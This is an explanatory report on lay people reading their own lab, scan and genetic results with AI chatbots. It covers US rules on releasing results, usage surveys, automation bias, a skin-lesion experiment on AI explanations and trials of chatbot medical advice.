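# Lay people acting on AI explanations of their own medical results

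## Reading a medical result with an AI tool: the background

Many people now see the results of their blood tests, scans and genetic tests before a clinician has discussed them, and some paste the results into a chatbot and ask what they mean. Most of these chatbots run on large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Within seconds they return a readable account of the result, often including a cause in the body. The person asking is typically a lay user, someone without clinical training who is reading their own or a relative's medical result. Lay users seldom have the medical knowledge to check the account, so it matters a good deal what the answer contains and how much of it is based on evidence about the particular patient.

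### Results that arrive before the doctor

In the United States, reading medical results with an AI tool has developed around a federal law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Act led to rules against "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information. These rules require a hospital to respond promptly when a patient asks for results, but not to send them out unasked. Journalists usually describe the rules as requiring immediate release, and in practice the difference is small. *The rise and withdrawal of the Requestor Preferences Exception*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Reed Smith, quotes federal guidance under which a policy of delaying lab results for any period so that the doctor can look first would probably count as interference. Results therefore tend to appear on the patient portal, the website or app that displays a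 patient's records, at about the time they reach the doctor.

The exceptions are narrow. A doctor may withhold a particular result if they judge that this would substantially reduce a risk to someone's life or physical safety, and a hospital may generally respect an individual patient's request to wait. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed adding patients' timing preferences to the regulations, but in December 2025 it moved to withdraw the proposal. Vaidya reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) that the department's October 2026 rule on health software postponed decisions on information blocking.

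Some states delay the electronic release of certain results. Since September 2025, Texas has barred release until the third day for pathology and radiology reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer and for results that may reveal a genetic marker. Kentucky has a similar law. According to Reed Smith, a hospital that obeys such a law should be safe from an information-blocking charge, but only until the state's waiting period ends. Meanwhile, federal policy continues to widen access. According to Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), a privacy rule that HHS issued in November 2026 sets a 15-day deadline for answering records requests and makes transfers to personal health apps free.

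Doctors' groups dislike the immediate release of test results more than patients do. AMGA, a trade group for healthcare providers, objects that the rules cover physical harm but not distress. In TechTarget's *Do information blocking, test result rules hurt patients?*, AMGA's regulatory director describes patients who learn of a serious illness on a Friday evening, can't reach a doctor until after the weekend, and search the internet for their prognosis. Some have left an emergency department against advice. But KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* cites a 2023 study in which 96% of the patients surveyed wanted immediate access even if their provider had not yet looked at the results.

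The same article describes the case of Judith Miller, a 76-year-old in Milwaukee whose routine blood results appeared online the day of the test. Her doctor wrote the next day that they were fine overall, and Miller wrote back to ask about two flagged values, a high carbon dioxide level and a low anion gap. While waiting, she put the results into Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, and found nothing alarming in its answer. After four weeks and a couple of reminders, the doctor ordered a repeat, along with an additional test that Miller had suggested. The results were normal.

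### Who asks, and with which tools

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, found that 34% of American adults consult chatbots about health. One in five adults used them to understand lab results, and one in four used them to work out what was causing symptoms. Use was more common among people with high incomes and among the young (44% of adults under 30, compared with 17% of those 65 and over).

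A poll of 1,343 adults taken a few months earlier by the health-policy nonprofit KFF (2026) produced similar figures. In it, 19% had used AI in the past year to explain a test, lab result or diagnosis, and 13% had at some point entered personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, into an AI tool. Of those who had consulted AI about physical or mental health, 28% said a major reason was that they had received results before they could discuss them with a provider. In June, KFF (2026) found that 29% were using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before.

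It is less clear how much these users trust the answers. In the March poll, 69% of people who had asked about physical health trusted AI tools a great deal or a fair amount for reliable health information. A Gallup poll reported by PBS found that only about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health advice. The questions differed, and people may well find a tool useful without believing all its answers.

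Technology companies have built products around this demand. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space within ChatGPT that could take in medical records, uploaded files and data from fitness apps. More than 70% of early testers kept discussing health in the ordinary chat window instead. OpenAI had therefore let users bring their connected records into any conversation, with permission, by the general US launch in July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The company then counted more than 300 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January. An Android version followed in November, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026).

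ChatGPT Health's closest rival is Microsoft's Copilot Health, which opened a waitlist in March. Like ChatGPT Health, it explains results in plain language, shows trends over time and helps users prepare for appointments. Microsoft AI's *Introducing Copilot Health* lists its inputs as data from over 50 wearable devices, records from more than 50,000 US hospitals and provider organizations, and lab results from the testing company Function. Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare in January, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health*. Medical Economics (2026) names Amazon Health AI among the tools that companies promote for interpreting lab results. Apple and the clinical AI company OpenEvidence launched an app and a study in November, Pifer Parduhn reports in *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app* (2026). The study examines what makes consumers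 trust AI health answers and how good those answers are.

### What patients gain

Users most often cite speed as their reason for turning to AI. In KFF's March poll, 65% of them called getting quick information or support a major reason. Some would otherwise have had no advice. About one in five could not afford to see a provider, and nearly as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

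Users also report understanding more. Nearly everyone Pew Research Center surveyed found chatbot health information at least somewhat helpful, though that measures how people felt about the answers, not whether they were accurate. Researchers in Colorado had ChatGPT summarize 30 radiology reports and asked patients about the summaries. In 108 of 118 valid responses, patients said the summary clarified the report, according to KFF Health News. However, all 118 responses came from only four patients, who in a few cases said they were more confused than before, and the summaries sometimes gave a finding too much or too little weight. Relatives can benefit too, since some patients use these tools to translate discharge instructions for family members who do not speak English, according to an opinion piece in Alberta Doctors' Digest.

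Miller's reading led her to propose a test, which her doctor agreed to order, and she credits Claude with helping her organize her questions. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, calls the trend "generally healthy" in Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI*, but says he can spend ten minutes of a fifteen-minute visit talking a patient out of something a chatbot got wrong.

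### Four parts of an AI answer

Miller's low anion gap is a convenient value to take apart. Suppose that an AI tool gave the following answer to a question like hers (the wording is invented, the physiology is standard):

1. The anion gap is your sodium minus the sum of your chloride and bicarbonate, and yours is just below the laboratory's normal range.
2. A slightly low gap in someone who feels well rarely points to serious disease.
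3. Yours is low because your albumin has dropped. Albumin is a blood protein that carries negative charge, and it accounts for most of the gap.
4. Ask your doctor to measure your albumin and repeat the panel.

The translation of the jargon (1) is easy to check with a reference book and a subtraction. The interpretation of the result (2) rests on experience with many patients, and could be true in general but false for this one. The albumin sentence (3) is a mechanistic explanation, an account of the bodily cause of a result. It is the most specific of the four claims and, unless someone has measured the albumin, the least supported. The last part (4) is advice to act.

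Miller's two abnormal values may instead reflect a single abnormality, because the "carbon dioxide" on an American blood panel is mostly bicarbonate, which the anion gap formula subtracts. With sodium at 140, chloride at 106 and bicarbonate at 25 millimoles per liter, the gap is 140 − (106 + 25) = 9. If the bicarbonate reading rises to 31 and nothing else changes, the gap falls to 3. An error in one measurement could therefore have produced both abnormal values. Her normal repeat test is consistent with either such an error or a temporary change in her body, and the published account doesn't include enough information to tell which occurred.

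The invented advice happens to be safe, because an albumin test would expose a mistake about albumin. Advice to eat more protein would assume the mechanism is right without checking it. The harm from an unsupported explanation depends largely on whether the advice tests the explanation or assumes it, and that harm can be severe. Scientific American reports that a 75-year-old Seattle man with a treatable leukemia died after reportedly refusing treatment because of AI-generated evidence that wrongly suggested he had a rare complication.

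OpenAI describes its product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and Microsoft uses similar words. But Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* also invites users to ask what their symptoms might mean, what their lab results say and what kind of care to look for. These questions cover meaning and advice as well as translation, and it is hard to see how a tool could answer them fully without making a diagnosis. The quality of the advice is also in dispute. An OpenAI executive said in July that its latest models correctly recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time in the company's own evaluations, whereas a Medical Economics headline in April reported that ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in a first independent test. The models had changed in between, so the figures do not strictly conflict.

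### Two senses of "explanation"

An explanation can be about the patient's body, such as why the anion gap is low, or about the software, such as why the model generated a sentence about albumin. Writers on AI often mean the second kind. For example, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, use "mechanistic explanation" for an account of how language models work and why they err.

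A language model can give a bodily explanation for a result without any evidence for it. Medical writing often links low anion gaps to low albumin, so when a user mentions a low gap, the model is likely to produce a sentence joining the two, whether or not anyone has measured that user's albumin. The word "because" then makes a general fact about patients look like a finding about one of them. Miller seems to have understood this, telling Scientific American, "It's just following up words that were probable."

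Asking the model for its reasons does not settle the matter, because the reply is more text from the same process and may not describe the computation that led to the first answer. An albumin value would help, and a connected medical record may contain one. This is a real argument for the new health products, but more data does not guarantee a sound reading. Alberta Doctors' Digest recounts a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT Health received a decade of a healthy reporter's Apple Watch data and gave the reporter a failing grade for heart health. The reporter's cardiologist dismissed the grade, and the assessment varied widely when the reporter asked again.

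Genetic results are a harder case, because there may be no second test to order. A genetic variant is a difference from the usual DNA sequence. Laboratories weigh the evidence on each variant and call it pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign (harmless), adding "likely" when the evidence is weaker. If the evidence does not show whether a variant causes disease, they call it a variant of uncertain significance, or VUS. A chatbot can still explain a VUS with a sentence such as "this variant removes a charge the protein needs". That may be correct about the protein, but it does not show whether losing the charge makes anyone ill, and a reader may mistake it for evidence that it does.

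### Confidence and accuracy

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, including when the output is wrong. The term describes behavior more than attitude, so someone who says they have little trust in chatbots may still do what one suggests. Explanations do not reliably prevent it. Zhou and colleagues, summarizing earlier experiments with AI advice, write that explanations made people rely more on the advice without making them better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

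Explanation-induced overconfidence occurs when an explanation raises readers' confidence more than it raises their accuracy. To detect it, a researcher has to measure both confidence and accuracy in readers with and without the explanation. For example, 60% of readers might judge a result correctly without an explanation and feel 60% sure on average. If a second group, given the explanation, is also right 60% of the time but feels 80% sure, the explanation has raised confidence by 20 percentage points without improving accuracy.

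A source is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true. One can measure calibration separately for the tool and the reader, and the results may differ because a reader can take a hedged answer as certain. A well-calibrated source can still be uninformative. Someone who answers "50%" to a long run of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes, is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answers are yes, so a calibration score means little without an accuracy score.

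## The skin-lesion experiment: explanations help when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how different kinds of AI explanation affected people's accuracy and confidence in judging photographs of skin lesions. They posted a preprint in December 2025, and Nature Medicine published the study on August 4, 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department.

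### The design

In the spring of 2024, the researchers recruited 623 people online who had no medical training. After a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, each participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. An image classifier that the team had trained also labeled every photograph. The team chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on exactly 10 of the 12 for every participant (83.3%), which is close to its real accuracy.

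Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI's output, assigned at random. The simplest version gave the verdict and the classifier's confidence. The other three added a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, three similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation.

The written explanations came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images. GPT-4V made no diagnosis itself. It received the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, with an instruction to explain that diagnosis to a lay person in short bullet points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's actual decision process and plausible if it seems coherent to a reader. GPT-4V's explanations could at best be plausible, because it had no access to how the classifier had reached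 its diagnosis.

The order also varied. Some participants answered first, then saw the AI's output and could change their minds. The rest saw the AI's output from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. Everyone rated their confidence both times.

### Gains and losses for lay readers

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the AI mostly reduced false alarms and did little to help people catch cancers. The gap in accuracy between light and dark skin also narrowed, from about 3 points to 1.7.

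The averages conceal large movements in opposite directions, depending on whether the AI was right:

| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

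All changes are in percentage points. Even the AI's verdict alone produced automation bias, and the written explanation made both effects about 1.5 times as large (13.4 vs. 8.6, and 21.1 vs. 14.6).

The statistical evidence for a difference between the written explanation and the bare verdict is weaker than the table suggests. Taken separately, the extra gain when the AI was right could easily be chance (p = 0.18, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect), and so could the extra loss when it was wrong (p = 0.11). However, the gap between the two situations grew significantly, from 23.2 points with the bare verdict to 34.5 with the written explanation (p = 0.03). The data therefore support the claim that written explanations made people follow the AI more closely, but they don't show precisely how large the benefit or harm was.

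The losses are larger than the gains partly because people were already right about 70% of the time without help. Correct advice could therefore fix only the other 30% of answers, while wrong advice could spoil 70%. If people were equally accurate at the start on the photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong, which may not be true, the AI with explanations corrected about 44% of their wrong answers (13.4 of 30.3 percentage points) and spoiled about 30% of their right ones (21.1 of 69.7). Without explanations, the shares were 28% and 21%. By this rough estimate, people were somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice than correct advice, and explanations made them more likely to follow both.

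Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people given written explanations still improved about 9 points more than those given similar photographs and at least 11 points more than those given heat maps. Lay readers apparently could not tell weak written explanations from strong ones. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

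GPT-4V rarely invented a sign. More often it cited one that was in the photograph but ambiguous. In one case the classifier had mislabeled an irregular mole as a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma, but irregular moles have it too, so it did little to distinguish the two. A reader who checked the photograph would have found the asymmetry and perhaps felt reassured that the label was right. An explanation of a VUS that cites a charge the protein needs has the same weakness.

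To see who followed the AI most, the researchers classed participants as deferential if they were wrong on both photographs that the AI got wrong. Deferential participants were less accurate at the start (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others), and the lead author concludes that those who could benefit most from AI are often the most easily misled. Some of this difference comes from the definition, because a person who would have missed both photographs without the AI counts as deferential and also has a lower starting score. People with experience of skin disease were 13.5 points more likely to be deferential, which is a little worrying because the technology is aimed at patients.

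### Confidence and calibration

The experiment provides only partial evidence that explanations make people overconfident. On average, the written explanation did not inflate confidence. Average confidence rose by 1.9 points with the explanation and by the same amount with the verdict alone, while accuracy rose by more in both groups.

When the AI was wrong, the written explanations significantly weakened the correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy, compared with the other kinds of output. Zewe reports that users were more confident in their wrong answers when they had help from a language model. Correlation is a looser test than calibration, since people who are always 20 points too confident can still be most confident when they are right. But if readers' confidence no longer tracks their accuracy, it can't help them decide when to get a second opinion.

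A larger trial found a bigger rise in confidence, although it did not isolate the effect of explanations. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes the trial, in which Google's Rory Sayres and colleagues asked 2,345 people to imagine that a photographed skin problem was their own. With web search and other ordinary tools, 7.9% identified the condition and 41.2% were confident that they could. With a prototype AI app, 22.8% identified it and 62.3% were confident, so confidence rose by 21 percentage points and accuracy by 15. In a third group, panels of dermatologists secretly supplied the app's answers, but still only 36.2% of people identified the condition, so some of the difficulty lay in how people used the information. The AI app did not improve people's understanding of what to do next, a problem that recurs in trials of free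 conversation with chatbots.

### The accuracy at which explanations stop helping

The gains and losses measured by Xu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how good an AI must be before it helps lay readers. Let *a* be the share of cases on which the AI is right. With a written explanation, the average change in a reader's accuracy, in percentage points, is

13.4*a* − 21.1(1 − *a*) = 34.5*a* − 21.1

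At *a* = 0.833, the gains add 11.2 points and the losses subtract 3.5, which gives the overall improvement of 7.7. The change falls to zero when *a* = 21.1/34.5, or about 61%. Below that accuracy, readers are worse off with an AI that gives explanations than with no AI.

For the bare verdict, the same calculation gives 23.2*a* − 14.6, which reaches zero at about 63%. The difference between the two formulas, 11.3*a* − 6.5, is the explanation's contribution, which is negative when *a* is below about 58%.

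| AI accuracy | Change with written explanation | Change with bare verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +11.7 | +7.4 |
| 83.3% | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 70% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |

The break-even points for heat maps and similar photographs are also between 61% and 63%. The closeness of all four points suggests that explanations changed how strongly people followed the AI but did little to help them notice its mistakes. If so, an explanation is worth having roughly when the AI is already good enough to be worth following. In Zewe's article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, makes a similar point about the overall improvement: "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting."

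These thresholds assume that the two effects stay constant as the AI's accuracy changes, which nobody has tested. People might follow a poor AI less, at least if they knew about its mistakes. The effects also depend on how much readers already know, because a reader who is only guessing has fewer right answers to lose. The measured effects are imprecise, so the 58% figure could be far off.

Even so, the calculation shows why a tool's average accuracy is a poor guide to its value for uncertain results. If 70% of cases are clear, a tool that is right on 95% of clear cases and 55% of unclear ones has an overall accuracy of 83%, about the same as the skin classifier's. By the formula above, its explanations would make readers nearly 12 percentage points more accurate on the clear cases and 2 points less accurate on the unclear ones. Variants of uncertain significance are unclear cases by definition.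 A tool that calls them harmful or harmless could well be inaccurate enough that its explanations make readers less accurate, and there is often no settled answer to check it against.

Unlike the participants, a reader with a VUS already has a correct answer, because the laboratory has told them that the variant's significance is uncertain. If a persuasive mechanism convinces them that the variant is harmful, or harmless, it replaces that answer with a claim that the evidence does not support. This is a risk even if the claim later turns out to be true.

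### Physicians and medical students

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, on the much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. They could enter up to three diagnoses. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI raised that by about 21 percentage points. Physicians improved most with the AI's verdict alone (25.8 points) and least with the written explanation (17.7), although the difference was not statistically significant.

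When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to training, which lets physicians check an explanation against what they already think, whereas lay people use it to form an opinion. Written explanations also raised the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, from 0.08 without the AI to 0.49.

This contrast is hard to interpret because the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. They scored 11.5% unaided, so they would have got most of these cases wrong whether or not they followed the AI. Flat accuracy when the AI was wrong is therefore compatible with both resisting its advice and deferring to it.

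The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students to compare people with different training. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and 7.3 points higher among people who knew less about skin disease. But here too, low accuracy alone could make someone count as deferential. Someone with an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would miss two in a row 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885) without any AI. The gap between students and physicians may partly reflect differences in what they knew about skin disease.

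Wrong advice can clearly mislead doctors who start from a higher level. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology multiple-choice questions, then let them revise their answers after seeing an AI's answer with cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in its citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to agree with the AI may have judged its citations more generously.

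Other results on clinicians are mixed. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomized study in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* found that dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate with AI that gave explanations than with the same kind of AI without them. Expertise probably protects people to some degree, but the physicians' flat result in the skin-lesion experiment is poor evidence of how much.

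### From photographs to a patient's own results

Several features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about patients who ask a chatbot about their own results. GPT-4V is now an old model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have sounded more confident because they told it to list only signs it was certain of and say nothing else. A current chatbot would usually reach its own verdict, and might add doubts or ask a question. It would also defend a wrong answer better, so it is unclear whether newer models would make the harm larger or smaller, though greater accuracy would make wrong verdicts less common.

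Participants judged photographs of strangers' skin and knew nothing about the patient's age or history. A person worried about their own mole may know that it has changed. They have more reason to check the AI's answer, but also more reason to want reassurance. Participants had to choose between two answers and could not choose the sensible option of showing the lesion to a doctor. Half of the lesions in the pool were melanomas, a far higher share than among the moles people ordinarily worry about.

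The explanations also described visible signs, whereas mechanistic explanations of blood tests or genetic variants describe processes that a lay user cannot see. Users seem likely to rely more on the AI with these explanations, but the experiment did not test this.

Lay people may find it easier to check an AI's explanation against text than against an image. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 people to classify written radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Participants had no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance. Participants could read the whole report, which may have helped them judge the AI's reasoning. Average accuracy was also highest with explanations in the skin-lesion experiment, so the two results do not conflict.

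### Explanations that argue both sides

If one-sided explanations make people follow the AI whether it is right or wrong, an explanation that includes the case against the answer might help them tell when it is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems chosen because the participants could seldom solve them. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

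People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised both figures, to 74.0% and 58.0%. With arguments for and against, people accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones. This was the only version that clearly increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

However, this evidence is thin because each version had only 25 participants. That makes about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of roughly 7 points. The drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about one standard error. The one-sided explanations also raised the share of correct judgments from 53.8% to 58.3%, although the AI was right only half of the time. At that accuracy, the calculation from the skin-lesion data predicts a slight loss from adding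 an explanation. Judging whether an AI's answer is correct is a different task from classifying a lesion, but the result is a reason not to treat 58% AI accuracy as a general threshold.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations were informative. They rated 83% of the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, more than for any other version, although a different model had written those explanations after the answer was produced. For the text that the answering model had generated while reaching its answer, the figure was 56.5%.

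Sources are another possible safeguard. Palod and colleagues summarize an experiment in which sources and visible inconsistencies reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. The dermatology physicians show the limit of this safeguard. A citation that doesn't support the answer protects readers only if they notice the mismatch, and otherwise misleads them. A lay user is badly placed to notice it in a paper on protein chemistry.

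### Answering before the AI does

A common proposal is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They can then compare the two answers and may be less likely to accept the AI's automatically. The skin-lesion researchers favor this design, and Zewe describes a version in which the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

The experiment provides only modest evidence that people defer more when they see the AI's output first. Among lay participants, the deferential share averaged 8.4 percentage points higher in that order, but this was not statistically significant. Their final accuracy was nearly the same in either order. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians also became noticeably more deferential when the AI went first. In the preprint, the share of deferential physicians rose by 19 percentage points with written explanations, but statistical tests found no significant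 effect of order among physicians.

Answering first also leaves much of the problem in place. The 21-point loss must come from participants who answered first, because only they had an unaided answer to compare against. The dermatology physicians had also answered first, and they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to favor the AI. Warnings might add some protection. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made students in a mock diagnosis task less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

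Most people who ask a chatbot about a lab value have no diagnosis of their own to write down first. Someone with a VUS can start from the laboratory's classification. Before reading an AI's account of what the variant does to a protein, they could record that the variant is uncertain and ask the laboratory what evidence would change its class. None of these experiments tested that procedure, but it would give them something to compare with the AI's account.

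## Trials of lay people using chatbots: from a good answer to a good decision

Participants in the skin-lesion experiment read an AI's output but could not talk to the AI. Chatbot users have more to do, because they must describe the problem, work out which parts of the reply apply to them and choose a next step. A mistake at any of these steps can keep the model's knowledge from helping them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much of that knowledge carries over into users' decisions.

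### The Oxford trial

Between August and October 2024, the Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Each scenario included irrelevant details, as a real medical history would. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose the service they needed on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering, and any match with their list counted as correct.

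The team randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

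The groups did not differ detectably in their choice of service. About 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people tended to choose too little care. The models were less accurate at choosing a service than at naming a condition. Even with the full scenario, they picked the right service only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who always received and followed their best recommendation would still have gone to the wrong place in more than four cases out of ten. The gap between model and user was about 13 percentage points for choosing a service, compared with about 60 for naming a condition.

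Bean and colleagues conclude on their project website that people are "better off using online searches or our own judgment". The trial supports this for identifying conditions, but it supports only the weaker claim that the chatbots didn't help people choose what to do.

Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 were about as confident in their choice of service as the control group, and users of Command R+ were less confident. GPT-4o's users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing a service.

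### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see how far each model's knowledge traveled:

| Group | Model named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Model mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions per participant answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
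| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Some of the loss happened because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the team read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

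The models made mistakes of their own. In one conversation, the model gave both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. In another, it focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

Two conversations about the subarachnoid hemorrhage show how hard it can be to separate the user's mistakes from the model's. Both users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the user who also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. The first user had described "the worst headache I've ever had", according to *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026). A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Even without that detail, a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming enough that rest was poor advice.

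More of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. On average, a relevant condition appeared in about 69% of conversations, 26 points below the models' rate when tested alone. Participants' answers included one at least 34 points less often than the conversations did. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often, yet its users listed the fewest.

Participants seem to have had little idea which suggestions to keep. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the models' suggestions. Keeping 1.33 of 2.21 conditions at random would retain any given one about 60% of the time. That alone would reduce 69% to about 41%, not far above the actual result. This estimate is rough because some participants will have named conditions that the model never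 mentioned.

This seems to differ from the skin-lesion experiment, in which written explanations made people follow the AI more closely whether it was right or wrong. The reason may be that the skin classifier gave a single answer, whereas the chatbots usually gave several possibilities and left the user to choose. Automation bias requires a clear output to follow, although two participants did take the model's tone as a cue, and one of them explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

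### Telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025) tested more directly whether lay people can recognize a bad medical answer. The researchers took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online medical service, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians graded the AI's answers, 56% of which qualified as highly accurate. The team then ran three experiments with about 100 people each. Every participant read ten questions, each with a doctor's answer, an accurate AI answer or an inaccurate AI answer.

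In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, but rated their confidence at almost 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the second, they judged the answers without knowing the source. They called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They rated their likelihood of following the advice at an average of 4.00 out of 5 for accurate AI answers, 3.85 for inaccurate ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers, but these differences were not statistically significant. The three kinds of answer also did not differ significantly in how far they prompted people to seek medical attention.

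The third experiment randomly labeled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly had little effect, but people trusted accurate AI answers more when the label credited a doctor. That label did not significantly raise their trust in inaccurate AI answers.

The comparison with doctors is less worrying than it sounds. HealthTap's doctors wrote short, hurried replies, some with spelling mistakes, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's, so they may have been responding to clearer writing. An "inaccurate" answer could also be doubtful rather than dangerous, since an answer counted as inaccurate if three physicians graded it "maybe" and the fourth "yes". It is more worrying that participants were nearly as willing to follow the AI's inaccurate answers as its accurate ones.

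All of these ratings record what people thought they would do in someone else's position. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, cites experiments in which people reported weaker intentions to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. It warns that this evidence also rests largely on intentions rather than observed behavior.

### A better name, the same next step

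The dermatology trial described by Lutton distinguishes between naming a condition and knowing what to do about it. The prototype app displayed three to seven possible conditions with textbook photographs, and users could open each one to read about symptoms and treatments, but the app did not hold a conversation. Choosing a condition was therefore largely a matter of matching pictures, and users' accuracy at naming it nearly tripled.

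Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* reports that the app also made people more likely to name a condition at all. The article's figures imply that 33.4% named a wrong condition without the app and 39.5% did with it. So the app increased both right and wrong answers, but right answers rose more.

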